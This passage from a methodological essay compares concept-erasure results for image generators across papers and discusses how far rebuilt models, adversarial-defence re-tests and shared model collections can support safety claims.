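Comparing the same method across papers is harder still, because nobody has tried to match the conditions. Van Gogh's style is one of the most common targets, and *To Generate or Not?*, from 2023, and a second study both tested the same three methods on it with ordinary prompts. The table gives the share of images that a classifier still attributed to Van Gogh, with the UnlearnCanvas average over 50 styles for comparison.

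| Study | ESD | Forget-Me-Not | UCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *To Generate or Not?* | 2% | 10% | 62% |
| Second study | 5.78% | 21.56% | 71.44% |
| UnlearnCanvas, all styles | 1.42% | 11.52% | 1.60% |

The small sample in the 2023 study could explain why the two studies' Van Gogh figures differ. That study used 50 images, so a single image accounts for 2%. The 95% intervals for its figures are about 0 to 11% for ESD, 3 to 22% for Forget-Me-Not and 47 to 75% for UCE, and each figure from the second study falls inside the corresponding interval. The second study's percentages correspond to whole numbers of images out of 900 (52, 194 and 643), so its sample was probably much larger and its figures more precise.

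All three figures are higher in the second study, so chance may not fully explain the difference. Prompts that describe the paintings more closely, or a classifier that labels images as Van Gogh more readily, would raise every score. The three methods rank in the same order in both studies, and the gap between UCE and the other two is too large for sampling error to explain.

That order does not hold in UnlearnCanvas, where UCE erases styles about as well as ESD. One reason could be that the average over 50 styles hides one that is hard to erase. Another difference is that "Van Gogh" in UnlearnCanvas is the name of a filter that the model learned during fine-tuning, not a painter whose work appears throughout the original training data. UCE's apparent success is also partly due to damage, since badly damaged images are unlikely to resemble any style, including the erased one. After UCE erased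 a style, the classifier recognised the right object in only 47.7% of the test images, compared with 94.0% for ESD.

### Nudity on the I2P prompts

Nudity results seem easier to compare because many papers use the same 4,703 I2P prompts. The table compares Chen and colleagues' results with those from the ESD paper and from Pham and colleagues.

| Source | Method | Provenance | Detector and unit | Before | After | Reduction |
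| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD paper | ESD-u | Authors' own model | NudeNet, body parts | 796 | 134 | 83% |
| Pham and colleagues | Average of seven methods | Mixed | NudeNet, body parts | 798 | 210 | 74% |
| Pham and colleagues | Selective Amnesia | As-is run | NudeNet, body parts | 798 | 20 | 97% |
| Chen and colleagues | ESD-u, one word | Rebuilt | Question-answering model, images | 986 | 275 | 72% |
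| Chen and colleagues | ESD-u, four words | Rebuilt | Question-answering model, images | 986 | 355 | 64% |
| Chen and colleagues | UCE, one word | Rebuilt | Question-answering model, images | 986 | 507 | 49% |
| Chen and colleagues | UCE, four words | Rebuilt | Question-answering model, images | 986 | 349 | 65% |

Chen and colleagues publish percentages rather than counts. But each of their I2P nudity percentages corresponds to a whole number out of 986, so the detector must have flagged 986 images from the base model. The totals for Pham and colleagues assume that their averages cover eight body parts.

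ESD-u scores 83% in its own paper and 72% in the toolkit, and the difference between counting exposed body parts and counting images could alone explain the gap. Covering only some of the exposed parts in an image lowers the body-part count but not the image count. In Pham and colleagues' test, the base model produced 798 exposed body parts in 382 images, or about two per image. If an erasure method left exactly one exposed part in each of those images, the body-part count would fall by 52% and the image count would not change.

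The detector has an even larger effect on the starting count. For the same prompts and base model, NudeNet flagged 382 images in the test by Pham and colleagues, human annotators working with Chen and colleagues labelled about 730 as nudity, and the question-answering model flagged 986. With 4,703 prompts, chance would change the NudeNet count by only about 20 images between batches.

The question-answering model receives an image and a yes-or-no question, and the image counts as nudity if the probability of "yes" is above 0.5. Chen and colleagues used the same four words in the question as they did for erasure, including "seductive". A clothed person in a suggestive pose could therefore count as nudity both before and after erasure, which would make ESD-u look weaker than it does in a count of exposed body parts. A higher threshold would probably remove some of these cases, but it would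 also miss some real nudity, so the measured reduction could rise or fall.

NudeNet's count depends on the confidence cut-off and on which body parts the tester includes. Chen and colleagues' list includes feet, armpits and bellies. In their comparison with human labels, NudeNet was right about nudity in 81.80% of images. Only 16% of those images showed nudity, so labelling every image as free of nudity would have been right 84% of the time. NudeNet can still be useful for comparing models under one fixed set-up. The ESD paper and Pham and colleagues' test have nearly equal base-model totals, so their results are the easiest to compare.

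Results differ between papers even when the weights are published. The ESD paper's counts amount to a 48% reduction for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but Chen and colleagues measured 12% for version 2.1. Neither team had to rebuild a model, but they tested different versions, so the detector explains only part of the gap.

ESD-u beats ESD-x with both word lists, in line with the ESD developers' advice, and AdvUnlearn beats both ESD variants. UCE's position is much less certain. In the toolkit's results, it is either well behind ESD-u or level with it, depending on whether the word list includes three extra words. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* reports a 74% reduction for UCE, while *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* reports almost none. A different threshold alone is unlikely to explain that gap, so the UCE models or the prompts probably differed too.

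## What a rebuilt model can show about a safety claim

An erasure paper usually makes two claims. The model claim is that a particular file of weights no longer produces, for example, nudity. The procedure claim is that running the code makes a model stop producing it. Someone who downloads an erased model relies on the model claim, while someone who wants to erase a different concept or change a different base model relies on the procedure claim.

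Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, distinguish in the same way between a "model" (one set of weights) and a "learning approach" (everything that goes into producing it). They measured how misleading a single model can be by comparing an approach with itself. For each of seven text-labelling tasks, they trained the same network 100,000 times with different seeds, divided the results into two groups and compared pairs of models with a standard significance test. Since the models differed only because of their seeds, the test should have found a significant difference between the approaches in at most 5% of pairs. It found one in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task. When they compared the best of 50 models from each group, chosen on separate data, the rates were still between 9% and 29%.

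| Provenance | Model claim | Procedure claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released checkpoint | Tests it directly | Tests it once, perhaps on the best of several attempts |
| As-is run | Indirect evidence that depends on fidelity | Tests it on a concept the authors covered, if the run was faithful |
| Adapted run | Weak evidence | Tests whether it extends to a new concept, dataset or base model, if the run was faithful |

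One rebuilt model that passes a test is weak evidence that the procedure works reliably. If $n$ independently trained models all pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the procedure's failure rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. This bound is 95% for one model, 45% for five and 26% for ten, and it takes 59 models to bring it below 5%. A single failure refutes the claim that the procedure always works, but not the claim that it usually works.

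### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester can't get the original model, so they rebuild it and try to bring the erased concept back. A model fails this test if the concept returns. The rebuild is faithful if it gets the same result as the original would.

Let $p$ be the probability that the published model fails, $f$ the probability that the rebuild is faithful, and $u$ the probability that an unfaithful rebuild fails, regardless of what the published model would do. Bayes' rule gives

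$$P(\text{published fails}\mid\text{rebuilt fails}) = \frac{p\,[f+(1-f)u]}{pf+(1-f)u},$$

$$P(\text{published passes}\mid\text{rebuilt passes}) = \frac{(1-p)\,[f+(1-f)(1-u)]}{(1-p)f+(1-f)(1-u)}.$$

Nobody has measured $p$, $f$ or $u$ for erasure methods, so these values are invented. With $p=0.5$, $f=0.8$ and $u=0.9$, if the rebuilt model fails, the published one also fails with probability $0.49/0.58\approx0.84$. If the rebuilt model passes, the published one also passes with probability $0.41/0.42\approx0.98$.

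In an example with 100 rebuilds, 80 are faithful, and half of those fail. Of the 20 unfaithful ones, 18 fail and 2 pass. Unfaithful rebuilds therefore account for 18 of the 58 failures but only 2 of the 42 passes. A pass is stronger evidence than a failure here because unfaithful rebuilds rarely pass.

The table repeats the calculation with a lower fidelity, and with unfaithful rebuilds that fail only 10% of the time.

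| Fidelity $f$ | Unfaithful rebuilds that fail, $u$ | Published fails, if rebuilt fails | Published passes, if rebuilt passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

At a fidelity of 0.4, a failure raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.64, which is a small change given the work of rebuilding a model.

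Whether $u$ is high or low depends on the kind of mistake. Training for too few steps leaves the concept in place, so the rebuild fails. Training too hard makes it pass, as with the ruined Forget-Me-Not church model in the 2023 test by Pham and colleagues. In that case, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* points out more generally that a prediction can come true because a background assumption is false. A tester should therefore check that a model can still draw other things before counting a pass.

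The starting probability matters too. Suppose nine in ten published safeguards fail such tests. With $f=0.8$ and $u=0.9$, a failure of the rebuilt model raises the probability that the published one fails from 0.9 to 0.98. If the rebuilt model passes, the probability that the published one passes is only 0.82.

A failure also makes it less likely that the rebuild was faithful. In the original example, that probability falls from 0.8 to 0.69. If it starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.27. So developers who hear only that someone's rebuilt version of their method failed have some reason to suspect the rebuild.

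### When developers blame the run

Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, discuss how much a failed replication should count against the original result, and emphasise the auxiliary assumptions behind any attempt. For a rebuilt model, the main assumption is that the tester ran the code properly. If the only accepted sign of a proper run is that the safeguard holds, no failure can count against the safety claim. Philosophers call this circle the experimenter's regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reproducibility of Scientific Results* mention its resemblance to the Duhem–Quine problem, which is that a failed prediction doesn't reveal which of the assumptions behind it was wrong. Avoiding the regress requires evidence of a proper run that doesn't depend on the result of the safety test.

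Researchers who work on adversarial examples have argued about this for years. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a classifier mislabels it. A defence is a classifier designed to resist such images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. Only four had complete public code at the time. The team published its own re-implementations and reported breaking six of the nine defences completely and one partially.

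One of the six was stochastic activation pruning (SAP), which randomly switches off neurons each time the classifier processes an image and is more likely to keep the strongly active ones. It was not among the four defences with complete public code. Its developers averaged the classifier's output over many random passes, but Carlini, who wrote the new version, left that step out. To get the published accuracy of about 83% on ordinary images, Carlini then had to double the number of random draws that decide which neurons stay on. This kept more neurons on in each pass, which weakened the defence.

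Dhillon and Carlini (2020) corrected the mistake in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. Dhillon was the SAP paper's first author. Against the correct version, the 2018 attack did not reduce SAP's accuracy below the level its developers had claimed. Even after more than 10,000 steps, the attack made the classifier give a chosen wrong label less than half the time. Dhillon and Carlini then changed the attack to calculate each step on the network without pruning, while still checking the images on the network with pruning. This reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%, so the 2018 team had been right that SAP could be broken, even though they had run it incorrectly.

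The objection was more damaging to DEEPSEC, a 2019 benchmark whose developers re-implemented many attacks and defences. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) examined their version of a leading defence that trains a classifier on adversarial examples. The original defence trains a large network for 83 epochs on adversarial examples alone. The DEEPSEC team mixed in ordinary images and trained a small network for only 20 epochs. They then concluded that a weaker form of the same idea worked better, contradicting earlier results. Carlini checked this defence and four attacks, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

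These two cases suggest that developers who raise this objection should name what the tester did differently, because an objection that identifies no mistake is circular. Someone should then correct the mistake and repeat the test. For SAP, this meant restoring one setting and averaging over 100 passes.

Critics can reply that a safeguard is of little use to others if they can't rebuild it from its code, whoever made the mistake. This is right about the procedure claim, because anyone who wants to erase a new concept has to run the code. It doesn't count against the model claim if the developers have released the weights, because someone who downloads a working erased model doesn't need to make another.

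Researchers can also easily conclude too early that others can't rebuild something. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run the code of 211 papers for *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of AI models' ability to break defences. They allowed a few hours for each paper and succeeded with 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions, and they say they are not calling the papers wrong. They also warn that breaking a defence in their collection isn't conclusive, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version.

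Some of these obstacles only have to be solved once. Wang and colleagues describe an AI agent that couldn't install compatible image libraries and ran none of six experiments. A later agent followed a recorded installation procedure and ran all six without changing the research code.

Reproducing a method also takes skill and patience. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes trying to implement the methods of 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. Raff succeeded with 162 (63.5%), but the longest effort took four and a half years of intermittent work.

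The critics' reply is strongest when the tester followed the instructions and the release lacked something essential. For example, the MDU paper gives no learning rate for its unlearning stage, so if a tester guesses one and gets a poor model, the omission is at least partly to blame. A tester who uses a different value from the one specified is responsible for the result.

### How to make a rebuild more convincing

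The most useful check is to reproduce a published score before running the safety test. Athalye and colleagues did this for one of the defences they re-tested, which turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. They first confirmed the claimed 80% accuracy under the original developers' attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. The model they broke therefore behaved like the published one on at least one measure. A rebuilt erased model should match the published scores for both the erased concept and other concepts.

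The earlier example can be extended to show roughly how much a match matters. If, again with invented numbers, a faithful rebuild matches the published score 95% of the time and an unfaithful one 30% of the time, a match raises the probability that the rebuild is faithful from 0.4 to 0.68. If unfaithful rebuilds that match still fail the safety test 90% of the time, the probability that the published model also fails when the rebuild does rises from 0.64 to 0.77.

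A match with the published result is much weaker evidence if the tester had to adjust the settings to get it. Carlini's version of SAP matched the published accuracy on ordinary images, but only with twice the published number of draws. Dhillon and Carlini write that this discrepancy should have revealed the error. To guard against such adjustments, Wang and colleagues require their human testers to choose any unspecified seeds and repetitions before they see the scores. The testers must not keep tuning a procedure or repeating valid runs until the result approaches the published value. They keep corrected runs separate and record why they replaced the earlier ones.

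Good records let others find mistakes that the tester missed. Wang and colleagues require each score to come with the starting version of the code, the scripts and edits, the software and hardware, the settings and seeds, the raw outputs, and how the tester calculated the final number. The SAP error was found only because both teams had published their code.

Asking a paper's authors for a missing detail, such as a learning rate, takes little effort and may help a lot. Raff contacted authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. The replies may not have caused all of that difference. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research (2020)* points out that authors who know their results will reproduce may be more willing to answer, and that large replication studies in other disciplines found no similar benefit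 from involving the original authors.

The original developers can also check the finished result. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences, all of which had code that was public or available on request. Before submitting, Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team and offered to share code or adversarial examples. Twelve of the thirteen teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not respond. An acknowledgement like that largely settles whether the critics ran the code properly. Tramèr and colleagues limited their conclusion to the defences they had tested, and allowed that other versions of the same techniques might improve robustness.

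Running several seeds mainly helps with the procedure claim. Reimers and Gurevych recommend training each approach many times and comparing the whole range of scores. Repeated runs can also show that a published comparison means little. When Carlini ran one of DEEPSEC's attacks 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so many of the differences in the benchmark's results could be due to chance. However, running more seeds does not correct a systematic mistake in the rebuild.

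Results from released and rebuilt models belong in separate rows of a table. Carlini and colleagues include both versions of a defence when its developers and a third party have each implemented it. Wang and colleagues distinguish 631 results that require the full procedure from 398 that require only an evaluation, and they don't accept an evaluation as proof that somebody repeated the training. A paper on erasure could likewise report one average for released models and another for rebuilt ones. If only the rebuilt models fail, readers will know to ask whether they are faithful to the originals.

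Testers can publish the weights of the models they rebuild. Athalye and colleagues published their versions of all the defences, which let others find the fault in SAP. With both the weights and the code, the method's developers can run their own evaluation on the exact model that failed.

### A shared collection of models

Research on adversarial examples gradually moved from rebuilt defences to the developers' own models. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness (2019)* used the original code and pre-trained models "to prevent implementation errors", and criticised DEEPSEC for some incorrect implementations. Athalye and colleagues had already suggested that releasing code with a pre-trained model was perhaps the best way to make a claim testable.

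*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a public ranking. Developers who enter a defence must have a public paper and share the model's weights with the organisers, who test the model with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks that needs no tuning. Developers who run AutoAttack themselves can temporarily list a model without sharing it, but the organisers mark the result "unverified" and may remove it later.

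A low score on the original weights can't be the result of a bad rebuild. One defence had a published accuracy of 52.4% under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and the organisers reduced it to 7.4% by restarting one of its four attacks 30 times.

In the 2021 version of the paper, the ranking had 127 entries, and a public collection, the Model Zoo, contained 89 models. The organisers added models only with the developers' permission and provided a common way to load them. Not every missing model was secret, since the collection accepted only models written in one programming framework.

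A collection like RobustBench for erased models would save testers a lot of rebuilding but would be harder to organise. RobustBench ranks classifiers by accuracy under changes of a fixed size, whereas erasure researchers have not agreed on a list of concepts or a detector, and their results can depend heavily on both. Croce and colleagues also kept their test manageable by excluding some kinds of defence, including randomised ones such as SAP.

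Public models also become less useful as tests over time. Croce and colleagues note that researchers had tried new attacks on the same two popular defences so often that some attacks may have become specialised to them. On one of those defences, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points. A larger collection of public models helps with this, but anyone who wants to know whether an erasure procedure works on a concept that nobody has yet erased will still have to run the code.

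### When weights should stay private

The case against publishing every erased model is strongest for language models whose original weights are private. An unlearned version would give outsiders most of the original's abilities, and further training might restore the rest. Even the corrected TAR model regained much of its hazardous biology knowledge when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it. Developers can't recall downloaded copies if a safeguard turns out to be weak, so the weights that outsiders most need to examine may also be the most dangerous to publish.

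This argument is much weaker when the base model is public, as Stable Diffusion is, though licences and the risk of revealing an erased name may still be reasons for caution.

If developers keep everything private, the public has to rely on the developers' tests. Qi and colleagues warn that evaluations can easily make safeguards appear more durable than they are. Secrecy may also only delay outsiders. Raff mentions that people were already trying to reproduce GPT-2 in 2019, while OpenAI was withholding information and data over security concerns.

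Controlled access is a possible compromise. RobustBench requires developers to share weights with the organisers, but "not necessarily publicly". The developer of an unlearned language model could similarly give the weights to an independent tester, under an agreement that lets the tester publish any result. The tester would also publish the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so that anyone who later receives the weights can confirm that they have the same model. The tester would need the weights because prompt access alone doesn't allow fine-tuning attacks or searches that use the model's gradients.

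RobustBench is only a partial precedent, since its models are image classifiers that would do little harm if they leaked. Private testing also moves some of the trust from the developers to the tester. Readers can't repeat the test, and developers who choose their own tester may pick a lenient one. Giving the same weights to two teams, at least one of which the developers did not choose, would reduce both problems. It would also make mistakes like the one in the SAP re-test easier to catch before publication.
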